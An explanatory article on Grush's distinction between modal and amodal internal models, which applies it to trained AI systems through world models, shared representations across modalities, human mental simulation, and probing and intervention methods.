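# Modal and amodal internal models: do trained AI systems represent the world in a form they can plan with?

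## What is an internal model, and what makes one modal or amodal?

An internal model is a part of a system whose states track something outside the system and can be used to predict it. A ship's navigation team keeps one on a chart, where a pencil mark stands for the ship. The team moves the mark forward to work out where the ship will be at the next check. In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works in much the same way, with the brain running small-scale models of reality to predict an action's results before the body takes it. Control engineers build such models into machines, and AI researchers now ask whether artificial neural networks form them during training.

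Internal models differ in what they keep track of. A model can predict the next sensory input directly, such as the next image from the current one. Or it can keep track of the things that cause the inputs, such as objects and their positions, and produce an image from them only when one is needed. In *The emulation theory of representation*, the philosopher Rick Grush (2004) called models of the sensory input modal (a modality is a sense, such as sight or hearing) and models of the organism and its surroundings amodal. He was writing about brains, but his definitions do not mention neurons and apply to machines with little change.

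### The forward model

Grush took his vocabulary from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines. A controller issues commands, and the controlled process is whatever they act on. When a person reaches for a cup, the motor centres of the brain are the controller and the arm is the process. The controller has to work backwards from where the hand should end up to the commands that will bring it there. The arm works forwards, moving from its present position to a new one in response to a command.

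A forward model imitates this forward direction. It receives a copy of each command and predicts the feedback the real arm will produce. Grush calls such a device an emulator, which gives his theory its name.

One advantage of an internal model is speed, because it can make predictions without waiting for signals from the limbs to reach the brain. The best evidence Grush cites is a 1995 experiment by Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, in which people moved a hand they could not see and then estimated where it was. They overestimated how far it had moved. The error grew as the movements lengthened from half a second to about one second, then shrank for longer movements. This pattern fits a prediction that drifts until delayed feedback starts to correct it, and neither prediction nor feedback alone can explain it.

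The forward model can also run off-line, which is the use that matters for planning. Suppose the brain blocks its commands from reaching the muscles, ignores the senses, and keeps sending copies of the commands to the forward model. The model then predicts the consequences of movements that never happen. Grush compares this to a pilot in a flight simulator. On a rival account of motor imagery, the motor centres simply run by themselves, which he compares to a pilot waving hands and feet with no simulator attached. Commands alone do not determine what the pilot would see, so something has to turn them into consequences.

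A rollout is a series of predictions in which each one is the starting point of the next. Planning here means choosing an action by predicting the consequences of several and comparing them. Murphy, a robot that Bartlett Mel described in 1988, planned this way with a very simple system. It had an arm with three joints, a video camera, and a grid of 64 by 64 units, each holding one pixel of the camera's image. As the arm moved, the units learned to predict the next image from the current image and command. After enough practice, Murphy could disconnect the arm and camera and send its commands to the grid alone. The pictured arm moved among the pictured obstacles, backed out of dead ends, and eventually reached the target. Murphy then reconnected the real arm and carried out the successful path in one go.

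### State, measurement and correction

The state of a process is the set of facts about it that determine what happens next. An observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment. *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* (Grush, 2002) illustrates the difference with a pool table filmed by a poor video camera. The state is the position and momentum of every ball, and the observation is a blurry picture.

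Two equations describe the situation. The first says how the state changes:

r(t) = V r(t−1) + e(t) + n(t)

Here r(t) is the list of state variables at time t. The matrix V contains the process's own laws of motion. The term e(t) is any predictable outside influence, such as a stroke of the cue (for a controlled process, it is the command), and n(t) is unpredictable disturbance, such as a draught across the table. The second equation says what the sensors deliver:

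S(t) = O r(t) + m(t)

The measurement matrix O determines which state variables appear in the signal and in what form, and m(t) is sensor noise. Measurement usually loses some information. For example, a single sharp photograph of a pool table shows where the balls are but not how fast they are rolling.

The Kalman filter, a standard engineering method from 1960, estimates the state from the noisy signal by repeatedly predicting and correcting. To predict, it applies V to its last estimate and adds e(t). To correct, it applies O to the predicted state to get the expected signal, and subtracts this from the actual signal. It then converts the difference back into terms of the state and shifts its estimate by a fraction of that amount, called the gain.

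Suppose the state is a single number, a position that the sensor reads directly. The filter predicts 10, the sensor reads 12, and the gain is 0.25. The corrected estimate is 10 + 0.25 × (12 − 10) = 10.5, and the next prediction starts from there. The gain depends on how reliable the prediction and the sensor are. In this simple case, it equals the prediction's error variance divided by the sum of the prediction's and the sensor's error variances, so a gain of 0.25 fits a sensor whose error variance is three times the prediction's. A gain of 1 would move the estimate to 12, while a gain of 0 would leave it at 10 whatever the sensor reads, which is what happens when the filter runs off-line.

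In his reply to critics, Grush describes the Kalman filter as one clear special case of a looser scheme, in which a controller uses a model of some domain to cope with delay, interpret signals or try out actions. He does not say that the brain computes an exact Kalman filter. Ship navigators, for example, project the ship's position, take bearings, and settle on an estimate in between. They rely more on the projection when the bearings are bad and more on the bearings when the currents are strong, without calculating any gain.

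### How the model works and what it is a model of

A forward model of the arm could be a lookup table that stores past commands with their outcomes and, for each new command, returns the outcome of the closest match. Or it could be what Grush calls an articulated model, which has one component for each significant variable of the process, with components that affect one another as the variables do. In his example, a group of neurons whose firing rate corresponds to the elbow angle excites another group that corresponds to the arm's angular inertia. The controller can use either kind of model if the predictions are accurate. The difference should show in unfamiliar situations, where a table has no close match. Grush assumes that brains use something closer to the articulated kind, but leaves the question to experiment.

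Whether a model is modal or amodal is a separate question. Murphy's model is modal because its grid has learned to map a pattern of pixels and a command to the next pattern of pixels. No component of the grid stands for the arm, the hand or the elbow angle, and a given pixel may belong to the hand at one moment and to an obstacle at the next. Grush points out that a designer could instead have given the robot an amodal model, which would map the arm's joint angles and a command to the next joint angles. To get an image, this second Murphy would apply a mock measurement to the modelled arm, imitating what the camera does to the real one.

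Both robots could picture their arms moving, and both would be modelling something real, since the pixels follow regular rules. But the pixels follow those rules only because of the arm, so the same commands would lead to different images if the arm were rubber instead of steel. In the equations, the modal model treats the image as the state, so its measurement O changes nothing, whereas the amodal model treats the arm as the state and uses O to convert that state into an image.

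Grush lists several advantages of the amodal design. It can represent things that no sense is picking up, such as an object that passes behind an animal's back as the animal turns around. One model can serve several senses, since a visual measurement of it gives what the animal should see and an auditory measurement gives what it should hear. The controller can also read the model's state directly, without going through an image. If a predator is crouching behind a rock, some neurons can represent it there, even though an image made from the same model would show only the rock.

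A model can be modal or amodal whether it is articulated or a table, though the two distinctions are easy to confuse because the textbook amodal model is articulated and a crude sensory predictor is often a table. A table of past joint angles and commands would be amodal, since its entries describe the arm. Murphy's grid is arguably an articulated model of the image, with one unit per pixel and connections between neighbouring units that encode the image's regularities.

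### A ball behind a screen

A small example shows the advantage of the amodal format. A ball starts at cell 0 and rolls along a row of numbered cells, two cells per step. A screen hides cells 4 to 9 from a camera that records one frame per step.

| Step | Ball's true cell | What the frame shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ball in cell 0 |
| 1 | 2 | ball in cell 2 |
| 2 | 4 | screen only |
| 3 | 6 | screen only |
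| 4 | 8 | screen only |
| 5 | 10 | ball in cell 10 |

A predictor that receives one frame and has to produce the next gets the same input at steps 2, 3 and 4. The correct output is "screen only" at steps 2 and 3 but "ball in cell 10" at step 4, so any fixed rule from one frame to the next is wrong at least once. More training won't help, because the frame doesn't contain the information needed to choose the right output.

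A model with two variables, position and velocity, can track the ball behind the screen. At each step, it adds the velocity to the position and leaves the velocity unchanged. From (0, 2) it goes to (2, 2), (4, 2), (6, 2), (8, 2) and (10, 2), so it predicts that the ball will be in cell 10 at step 5. While the screen hides the ball, the model has no signal to correct its estimate and relies on prediction alone, like a Kalman filter with its gain at zero. The same rule works for a ball that moves three cells per step, which disappears after cell 3 and comes out in cell 12 at step 4.

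This comparison is unfair to the one-frame predictor because only the amodal model has memory. The amodal model carries its estimate of position and velocity from one step to the next, and it needs memory even to get started, since a single frame doesn't reveal the ball's speed. Suppose the other predictor receives the last five frames instead of one. Before step 5, these show the ball in cell 0, the ball in cell 2, and then the screen three times. A plain table can correctly pair that sequence with "ball in cell 10", and every entry in the table is an image or a sequence of images. So the ability to predict a hidden ball's return is evidence of memory, but it doesn't show whether the model is modal or amodal.

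The two designs respond differently when the setting changes. The five-frame table needs a separate entry for every speed, and it fails outright if a wider screen hides the ball for five frames or more. The position-and-velocity model needs only a new rule about which cells the camera can see. A sensory predictor with a longer and more sophisticated memory could close much of this gap, for instance by storing the ball's speed when it went behind the screen and counting the frames since. But those two numbers, together with the place where the ball went in, determine its hidden position, so the system would contain something very like position and velocity even though it outputs images. Classifying it would require examining what its internal variables represent as well as its output.

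Neuroscientists have studied versions of this problem in the laboratory. *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables* uses a task in which humans and monkeys moved a paddle to intercept a ball. The ball bounced off walls and spent, on average, the last 0.9 seconds of its path hidden behind a rectangle. The paper's networks, which explicitly represent the ball's changing variables, can reproduce patterns in the humans' and monkeys' behavior. A later monkey experiment, *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, used a similar task called "mental pong".

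### Objections and replies

Among the commentaries published with Grush's article, Wexler's *Two distinctions concerning emulators* (2004) attacked the modal half of the theory most directly. Wexler doubted that modal models have much application, because the present image and the present command are usually compatible with many different next images, a problem he calls sensory aliasing. The exceptions include a hand turning an object around the line of sight, which rotates the image, and the eye turning in its socket, which slides the image across the retina. But turning the object around any other axis reveals parts that were out of view, and moving the head makes near things shift more in the image than far ones. Predicting the new image then takes knowledge of three-dimensional shape and layout. Since a general amodal predictor would cover the easy cases too, Wexler suggested on grounds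 of parsimony that all predictors are amodal.

Grush accepted the limits but rejected the conclusion. He replied that parsimony counts for little because brains have a long and untidy evolutionary history, and that a predictor that handles only eye movements would still be useful in early vision. He could point to a 1992 recording by Duhamel, Colby and Goldberg, which showed that some neurons in the monkey's parietal cortex begin to fire just before an eye movement brings a stimulus into the part of the visual field they respond to. Wexler had cited the same result as one of the special cases. Grush also reminded his critics of a second model by Mel, which learned to predict how images of wire-frame objects change under rotation and zoom, including shapes that were not in its training data.

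Grush and Wexler disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Grush conceded that modal models have severe limitations and that real perception also needs amodal ones. Wexler's argument, like the one-frame version of the ball example, concerns prediction from the current input alone. Earlier frames often contain the missing information, because the way an image changes as the viewer moves depends on the shape and depth of what is in view. Aliasing therefore rules out modal models without memory, but shows only that prediction is difficult for those with memory.

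In *Modality, quo vadis?*, the neurologist Sathian (2004) objected to the term "amodal". Sathian accepted that the brain has amodal representations but wanted to reserve the term for language and abstract concepts. For perception and action Sathian preferred "multisensory", because the known brain systems that combine the senses seem to keep track of which sense is which. Certain parietal neurons, for example, code locations relative to the eye, while the position of the head or hand makes their responses stronger or weaker. Grush answered that his amodal model is multisensory in so far as several senses can feed and correct it. He kept "amodal" because "multisensory" is a poor description of how a person represents a silent, odourless object behind a screen. The person still represents the object as being in a particular place, though no sense detects it, and it is hard to see which sense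 that representation would belong to.

Later psychology has defined the terms more precisely, and Grush's usage is slightly unusual by comparison. In *Modal and amodal cognition*, Kaup, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) allow a modal representation to draw on several senses, provided that no component merges them into something independent of any sense. They also separate two scales. One runs from representations tied to a single sense to representations tied to none. The other runs from formats that preserve the structure of what they represent, as a map does, to symbolic formats that don't, as a sentence does. Their typical amodal representation is both tied to no sense and symbolic. Grush's model of objects in space isn't tied to any one sense either, but it keeps spatial structure, and he says it resembles neither a picture nor a sentence. His definition is more useful for the question of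 internal models, and under it an amodal model doesn't have to be made of words or symbols.

"Amodal" also has a third meaning, separate from the other two. Amodal completion is the perception of hidden parts of objects, as when a cat behind a fence looks like one whole cat. The psychologists Albert Michotte and Gaetano Kanizsa coined the term in the 1950s, but *Amodal Completion Revisited* (Gerbino, 2020) finds the basic ideas in earlier writers, including the philosopher Edmund Husserl. In one of Michotte's standard cases, an object passes behind a screen, and observers experience it as moving continuously although they see only its entry and exit. "Amodal" here describes experiencing something as present without the colour that marks what the eye sees. The example would suit research on either perception or internal models, but a person's report of the experience doesn't show which variables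 are in the model that produced it.

Gärdenfors (2004), in *Emulators as sources of hidden cognitive variables*, was sympathetic to the theory and extended it. We can sense the positions of a moving object but not the forces on it. A forward model that introduced force as a hidden variable could make more general predictions from the same input, and Gärdenfors suggested that such variables might also underlie object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. He added that it hardly matters whether a hidden variable has a counterpart in the world, as long as the model produces the right control signals. That may be true for a theory of control, but it means that successful control is weak evidence that a model's variables stand for real things, which is what makes a model amodal in Grush's sense.

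Webb (2004), in *Small brains and minimalist emulation*, used insects to ask how little a system can contain and still have an internal model. A fly that steers needs to discount the visual motion its own turn produces. An exact forecast would require a model of its muscles, wings, eyes and even the contrast of the scene ahead, which seems far too much for a fly. A rough scaling of the turn command might be good enough. In locusts, a plain inhibitory signal from motor areas to visual areas does a related job, but calling that a model seems a stretch. Webb concluded that these cases lie on a continuum with no obvious place to draw the line. Grush admitted that he would like a principled line but did not have one.

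He did offer a demanding criterion for when something represents at all. A thing represents something else if a system uses it as a stand-in. A chess player who tries out moves on a second board uses that board to represent the game. An orange sticker on the right button of an answering machine also helps its owner, but it doesn't stand in for anything. On this view, an inner state that varies with a fact in the world represents that fact only if the controller works with the state in place of the fact.

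### From brains to trained networks

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on a value that depends on the sum. This value is the unit's activation, and the activations of many units together are the closest thing the network has to a momentary inner state. In a recurrent network, the activations at one step feed into the next, which gives the network a memory. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on examples or increase the rewards it receives.

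A policy is the rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions, and it corresponds to Grush's controller. A model-based agent also has a transition model, which predicts how states change under actions, and it uses these predictions to choose actions or to learn its policy. Murphy in its second mode is an early example. A model-free agent learns to act well without anyone giving it a separate transition model or training one for it.

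"Model-free" describes how engineers built and trained an agent, but it doesn't specify what the trained network's activations track. Mel decided in advance that each of Murphy's units would hold one pixel, so we know what the units stood for. In most networks today, nobody assigns meanings to the units, and a model-free recurrent policy trained only on reward could still learn to keep track of a hidden ball's position and velocity from one step to the next.

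## How does the distinction apply to trained systems, and is it sound?

Discussions of AI world models often contrast a system that predicts pictures with one that keeps track of objects and plans with them. This contrast combines four properties that can come apart:

- the format of the prediction, such as pixels, words, joint angles or a learned vector
- whether the model's state has a separate part for each object
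- whether the model predicts the effects of actions
- whether anything uses the predictions to choose an action

Having a component for each object and being used for planning are separate properties. Mel's robot planned its actions with a grid of pixels that had no component for any object. A physics animation in a museum display has a position and a velocity for every ball, but it takes no commands and nobody uses it to make decisions.

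### Actions, states and latents

Planning depends most directly on whether a model covers the effects of actions, and convincing video can hide the lack of this. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes action-conditioned from passive prediction. An action-conditioned model learns p(o′ | h, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the history h and the current action a. A passive model learns only p(o′ | h), which averages over whatever actions people or robots took in the training data:

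p(o′ | h) = Σ p(a | h) p(o′ | h, a), summed over the actions a

Suppose a model is trained on dashboard video in which 70% of drivers turn left at a junction. It should forecast a left turn with probability 0.7, which is correct as a forecast of traffic. But a planner needs a prediction of what will happen if this car turns right, and the model has no input for the turn. Video without recorded actions is far more plentiful than video with them, so engineers often train on it first and add actions later.

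The format of a model's output also says little about what goes on inside it. For a single fixed environment with hidden state s, the correct prediction of the next observation is

p(o′ | h, a) = ∫∫ p(o′ | s′) p(s′ | s, a) p(s | h) ds ds′

Reading the formula from right to left, we work out which states fit the history, move each one forward under the action, and apply the measurement. This generalizes the Kalman filter's cycle. But the formula specifies the right answer, not how to compute it, so a network may approximate that answer without computing anything like a state.

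Many current world models compress the history into a latent, a learned internal vector, and predict the next latent rather than the next observation or state. Zhu warns against confusing the latent with the state. The state belongs to the environment, while the network computes the latent from its inputs. When some facts are hidden, the latent may approximate a probability distribution over possible states, or it may hold other information that happens to help. It may even hold no information, because an encoder that gives the same vector for every input makes the next latent perfectly predictable. Designers prevent this by, for example, making the network reconstruct its observations, making it predict rewards, or forcing the latents to spread out.

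In Zhu's terms, a latent is control-sufficient if an agent that sees only the latent can do as well as one that sees the whole history. A latent can meet this condition with little information. For example, if an agent only has to press a button when the ball comes out from behind the screen covering cells 4 to 9, a countdown is enough. A count of one step fits both a ball in cell 8 moving two cells per step and a ball in cell 9 moving three, so the countdown doesn't give the ball's position or velocity. It isn't an image either. Most learned latents are probably like this, neither sensory nor divided into objects.

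### Where the main kinds of system stand

The table below refers to four kinds of model. A recurrent latent model, such as Dreamer, updates its latent from the previous latent, the last action and the new observation, and learns partly by reconstructing observations. A feature predictor, such as V-JEPA, predicts latents for missing or future parts of a video without reconstructing pixels. A value-trained model learns its latent by predicting rewards and total future reward. An object-slot model has several vectors, called slots, and is meant to use one for each object.

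The entries describe what designers build in. Training can produce structure that nobody designed, so "not by design" doesn't mean "no".

| System | What it predicts | Separate parts for objects? | Effects of actions? | Does anything choose with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator | Video frames | Not by design | Only in versions with an action input | Only with an added planner or policy |
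| Recurrent latent model | Next latent, plus observations and rewards | Not by design | Yes | Yes, a planner or a policy in training |
| Feature predictor | Latents of missing or future input | Not by design | Only in versions with an action input | Only with an added planner |
| Value-trained model | Rewards and values, through a latent | Not by design | Yes | Yes, usually a search over actions |
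| Object-slot model | Next slots, often turned into images | Yes | In some versions | In some versions |
| Simulator written as code | Positions, velocities and other named quantities | Yes | Yes, if actions are among its inputs | Only if a planner calls it |
| Language model | Next piece of text | Not by design | Only as text describes them | No separate planner |
| Model-free policy | Usually only actions or their value | Not by design | No separate model of them | The policy chooses, perhaps without any model |

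The last column covers two arrangements. An agent can use the model to plan when it has to decide, as Mel's robot did, or a policy can be trained on the model's rollouts and afterwards react without running the model.

Language models are the hardest to classify. Their training text is full of actions and consequences. Completing "She dropped the glass and it" requires predicting a result from an action, while completing "The glass was in pieces because she" requires inferring an action from its result. Zhu points out that next-word prediction can therefore teach a policy, a forward model and its reverse, depending on the preceding text. We can't tell from a network's design which of these it has learned, or whether it uses one when it answers.

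Only two of the systems in the table have separate parts for objects by design. The others can still be amodal, because Grush's definition doesn't require objects. In his robot example, the amodal model represented the robot's own joint angles.

### What makes a format modal?

Grush's definition depends on what a model's variables stand for, and researchers have to find this out for the latent variables of a trained system. Philosophers have had the same problem with human concepts. They disagree about whether concepts share the format of perception or have their own amodal format, and Wajnerman Paz argues in *An efficient coding approach to the debate on Grounded Cognition* that the debate stalled because neither side had a clear test of format.

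One proposed test for whether a representation is modal is resemblance. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou holds that modal representations are analogical, meaning that their structure mirrors what they represent, as the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature. But many things that aren't sensory also mirror what they represent, such as the quantities in an analogue computer. Grush's joint-angle model, his standard example of an amodal model, mirrors the arm, so this test would classify it as modal. A stricter version requires resemblance to the sensory input. Early layers of many image networks pass because their units keep the layout of the picture, and Mel's grid passes too. A Dreamer-style latent vector generally fails because it has no such layout, but this only shows that the latent isn't picture-like, and it may still represent something in the world.

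Another proposed test is location: a representation is modal if it sits inside a perceptual system. This seems circular, since one must already know which systems are perceptual. Moving a representation also doesn't change its format. Some philosophers hold that concepts are copies of perceptual representations stored elsewhere in the brain, and the location test would rule out their view by definition. Location has a clear meaning in a network that joins an image encoder to a language model, because engineers can identify the border between the two. But picture-like information doesn't necessarily become word-like when it crosses that border.

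A third test is whether a representation responds to only one kind of input. It is the easiest to apply to networks, but it classifies almost everything as amodal. Wajnerman Paz describes neurons that respond to a particular number of items across different senses. Some researchers may call these neurons amodal, while others may call them multimodal, meaning that they combine contributions from several senses but remain sensory. Knowing which inputs activate a neuron can't settle this. In a network, a unit that responds to both the word "dog" and a photograph of a dog might simply detect either of two patterns, or it might track the presence of a dog. If it tracks the presence of a dog, it should also respond when the network has to infer the dog from a lead and a barking sound. Later stages should also use it in the same way whatever activated it.

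Wajnerman Paz's own proposal is to classify a code by why it exists. A code is modal if it meets a special demand of a perceptual task, and amodal if it meets only general demands or those of a non-sensory task. For example, representing 100 conditions takes 100 cells if each condition has its own cell. If each condition instead activates a pair of cells, and the pairs can overlap, 15 cells are enough, because they form 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. Needing fewer cells helps with any task, so overlapping codes count as amodal. Edge detectors in an image network seem a better example of a modal code, since they exploit a regularity of images. A record of where a hidden ball is would presumably be amodal even inside a video predictor, because the need to know where things are isn't special to vision.

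This test suits networks better than brains in one respect, because researchers can train the same architecture on a different task and see whether the code reappears, but they can't rerun evolution. They must still judge which demands are special to perception. The test also doesn't replace Grush's question, because a code could arise for general reasons and stand for nothing outside the network. Such a code would be amodal for Wajnerman Paz but wouldn't be part of an amodal model in Grush's sense.

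### Do networks share features across kinds of input?

Most of the evidence on trained networks concerns the input test. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on one representation of reality as they grow. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that a single language model places inputs with similar meanings near one another in a shared space, whatever their language or data type. Edits made in this space with one type of data predictably changed outputs for other types, which suggests that the model uses the space.

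Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that its model Claude shares features (patterns of internal activity that go with recognisable concepts) across English, French and Chinese. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), as quoted by Willison (2025) in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, reported that the feature that marks the eyes of a face made from keyboard characters also marks eyes in drawing code and in prose. All of these inputs reach the model as text, so the feature is shared across notations, not senses. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared real images with words in one multimodal model, LLaVA, and found overlapping features for most of the categories it examined, though it presents this as exploratory.

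*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) took such findings to suggest that separately trained vision and language models move towards "a shared, amodal semantic code". In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested how far the agreement goes, using the original study's measure on captioned photographs. For each photograph, the measure finds the ten most similar photographs according to a vision network, and the ten captions most similar to its own caption according to a language model. The score is the average share of photograph-caption pairs that appear in both lists. It was 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to choose from and 0.008 with 15 million.

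Agreement between images and text falls because a larger collection offers closer matches. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both networks pick it. In a huge collection, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of networks that both handled images, or both handled text, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collections grew, so a larger collection doesn't by itself destroy agreement. When Koepke and colleagues lengthened the lists of nearest matches in proportion to the collection, agreement between images and text held steady. The networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently, and those details matter for a model that has to track exactly where things are.

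High similarity scores can also come from architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another and found a similarity of 0.864 for networks with random weights but 0.612 for trained ones. Training had made the networks less alike, so a score of about 0.6 need not mean that models share a view of the world.

Even a network trained to match images with captions can store the same concept differently for images and for text. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) extracted features separately from the image and text sides of four such networks, then paired features that tended to be active together. In one network, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but their directions were 0.42 apart on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means perpendicular.

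Two networks can use different directions but arrange them in the same way, so that rotating one set lines it up with the other. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this idea with interventions. For each word, they computed the direction in a network's activity that most increases its tendency to output that word. They then found a single rotation that roughly aligned one network's directions with another's, and applied it to words they had left out of the fitting. In one test, they took "elephant minus dog" from a language model, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's activity for half of a picture of two dogs. Across many such swaps from four language models, three of them trained only on text, the vision-language model named the new object in the edited half 92% of the time, compared with 0.05% without the edit.

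This is much stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the transferred direction changes what the receiving network does. But the receiving network was trained on images paired with text. When Murphy and Brostow used image classifiers that had not been trained on text, a rotated word direction had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction, and transfer the other way reached 20%. The classifier's scores for closely related categories also rose about two-thirds as much as its score for the target. Even these classifiers were linked to language, because people chose their 1,000 categories from a dictionary of English nouns. Vision networks trained without such categories showed no alignment on this measure.

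How much a network shares between pictures and text seems to depend on the stage of processing. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models the same tasks as pictures and as text, such as counting objects in an image or words in a list. The components that mattered for each version overlapped by only 18% on average. Components that read the question or produced the answer could replace their counterparts from the other version with little loss, but those that processed the picture or the list could not. Image information came to resemble the matching text only in later layers of the language part, so it was still in a form specific to images well past the border that the location test relies on. Copying this later information back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap between the picture and text versions.

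Networks have features that respond across input types, and some of these features affect behaviour. An amodal internal model requires much more. A shared feature for "elephant" can help a network name an elephant in a picture or a sentence, but it doesn't represent where the elephant is or where it will be if someone opens the gate.

### Simulation, imagery and rules of thumb in people

Humans are the usual example of a system that predicts with an amodal model, though the evidence is disputed. *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition* (Balaban and Ullman, 2025) compares the mind to a video game, in which a physics engine tracks objects and updates their positions, and a separate graphics engine draws the result. It proposes that people's mental simulation has the same split. According to the entry on intuitive physics in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science,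 the mind turns a perceived scene into a spatial model of objects, advances the model step by step, and then optionally imagines how the outcome would look. This is very close to Grush's amodal model, in which the mock measurement is also optional.

People with aphantasia, who can't form visual images at will, provide some of the best evidence for the distinction. In a mental rotation task, people judge whether two drawings show the same object turned to different angles. They take longer when the difference in angle is larger, as if they were turning the object in their minds. People with aphantasia often do about as well as other people. Balaban and Ullman interpret this as a physics engine working without a working graphics engine.

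Luo, Gao and Deng (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy*, reject this reading. They argue that simulation and visual experience draw on the same finely detailed perceptual representations, and that in aphantasia the details are present but never reach consciousness. They note that researchers can decode object identity from parietal areas once thought to handle only space and action. They also cite twelve people who lost their imagery after brain damage. In all twelve, it affected regions connected to an area important for visual imagery, while prefrontal areas, which in their account monitor perceptual content, had no significant damage.

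The objection shows that the lack of a conscious image doesn't imply the lack of a sensory format, but it doesn't establish that simulation needs the fine detail. Finding information about an object's identity in a brain area doesn't show that mental rotation uses it, and an amodal format can also store information about how something looks. Luo and colleagues also argue that coarse spatial models are unlikely to be enough for AI, and note that robot controllers relying on a physics engine alone tend to be brittle. They attribute this partly to the engine's mismatch with reality, an accuracy problem that could affect a model in any format.

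If simulation doesn't require mental images, it's unclear why people have them. *Rendering aphantasia into the social realm* (Zeman, Digard and colleagues) suggests that imagery matters more for reliving and sharing experiences. Many people with aphantasia remember their own past as facts rather than scenes, though there are many exceptions.

Human mental simulation also has a low capacity. The Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* describes an experiment in which Balaban and Ullman showed people bouncing balls that vanished in mid-flight. People were fairly good at judging when one unseen ball would land but poor at judging two, even when offered money. They did much better when both balls stayed visible. The results fit a model that moves unseen objects one at a time, which is hard to reconcile with the impression of watching a whole tower of blocks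 collapse in the mind's eye.

On a rival account, people often don't simulate the tower but judge it from its appearance, using heuristics such as "if it's tall, it'll fall". Older experiments found that people make systematic errors that a faithful simulation wouldn't produce. For example, many expect a ball leaving a spiral tube to keep curving. Defenders of simulation reply that such errors largely disappear when people watch realistic motion instead of sketches. Several researchers now think that people switch between the two methods or combine them.

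The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds a condition that is also useful for networks. A step-by-step calculation counts as simulation only if its intermediate steps correspond to intermediate states of the world. A program can rotate an object by rearranging a table of coordinates, and the half-rearranged table needn't correspond to the object half turned. A network could correctly predict which towers will fall by using many layers that represent no stage of the fall, or by learning the rule about height. Testing it on a tall tower with a broad base would show whether it relies on the height rule, but distinguishing a simulation from a shortcut that predicts accurately would require examining the intermediate steps.

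## What would show that a trained system has a world model?

Researchers look for world models in two ways. They search a network's internal activity for variables that track the world, or they study a system's behaviour and work out what information its choices require. Internal evidence can show what a network's variables stand for, which Grush's distinction depends on. Behavioural evidence can cover the effects of actions, and researchers can collect it even when they can't see the network's activity.

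### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that reads a fact off a network's internal activity. Suppose a recurrent network has learned to predict the next frame in videos of the ball and the screen, and a researcher wants to know whether it tracks the ball while the screen hides it. The researcher makes new videos with a program that also records the ball's true cell, plays them to the network, and saves its activations at every step. The probe then learns to predict the cell from the activations. Most probes are linear, which means that they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results:

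estimated cell = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the activations, and training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b. The researcher then tests the probe on videos it wasn't trained on. If the probe gives the right cell when the ball is hidden, the network's activations contain the ball's position.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the ball's position itself, even if the network merely stored the old frames. Its success would then be little evidence that the network tracks the ball. Even a linear probe can fit many patterns when it reads thousands of activations, so its score needs a baseline, such as the score of the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

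A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain the information, but the network may never use it. Researchers test whether it does by editing the activations, which is called an intervention. In a toy network with two activations, 3 and 1, a probe might add them to read a ball's position as cell 4. The smallest edit that changes the reading to cell 6 adds 1 to each activation. The rest of the network then runs on the edited values. A ball that moves two cells per step reappears in cell 10 after three steps if it starts in cell 4, but after two if it starts in cell 6. If the network now predicts the ball's return one step earlier, it was using the position that the probe reads. A garbled prediction would show only that the edit had disrupted the network.

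### A definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, built a definition out of these methods. They cut the network f in two. The first part, f₁, turns the input into internal activity, and the second part, f₂, turns that activity into the output. The input comes from the world through an observation function α, such as a camera. The activity contains a world model if there are a simple function g and a simple description φ for which

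g(f₁(α(W))) = φ(W) for every state W of the world.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner. W is the living room and everything in it, α is the robot's camera, and the network turns camera images into motor commands. The description φ gives only the robot's position on a floor plan. If the robot stands two metres from one wall and three from another, φ gives (2, 3). Passing the camera image through the first part of the network and then the probe g should also give (2, 3), and the two results should match wherever the robot goes. Since trained networks are rarely exact, they accept a close match.

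Without the word "simple", every network would pass, because we could choose any g and define φ as its output. Researchers often restrict g to linear functions or to the value of a single neuron. Restricting φ is harder because nobody can write an equation for a living room. Li and colleagues settle for descriptions that a person can understand and apply, and admit that this is vague.

The definition concerns the inside of the network, so perfect performance isn't enough to meet it. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. The definition also suits Grush's question fairly well, since a vacuum cleaner that met the definition would have an amodal representation of its position.

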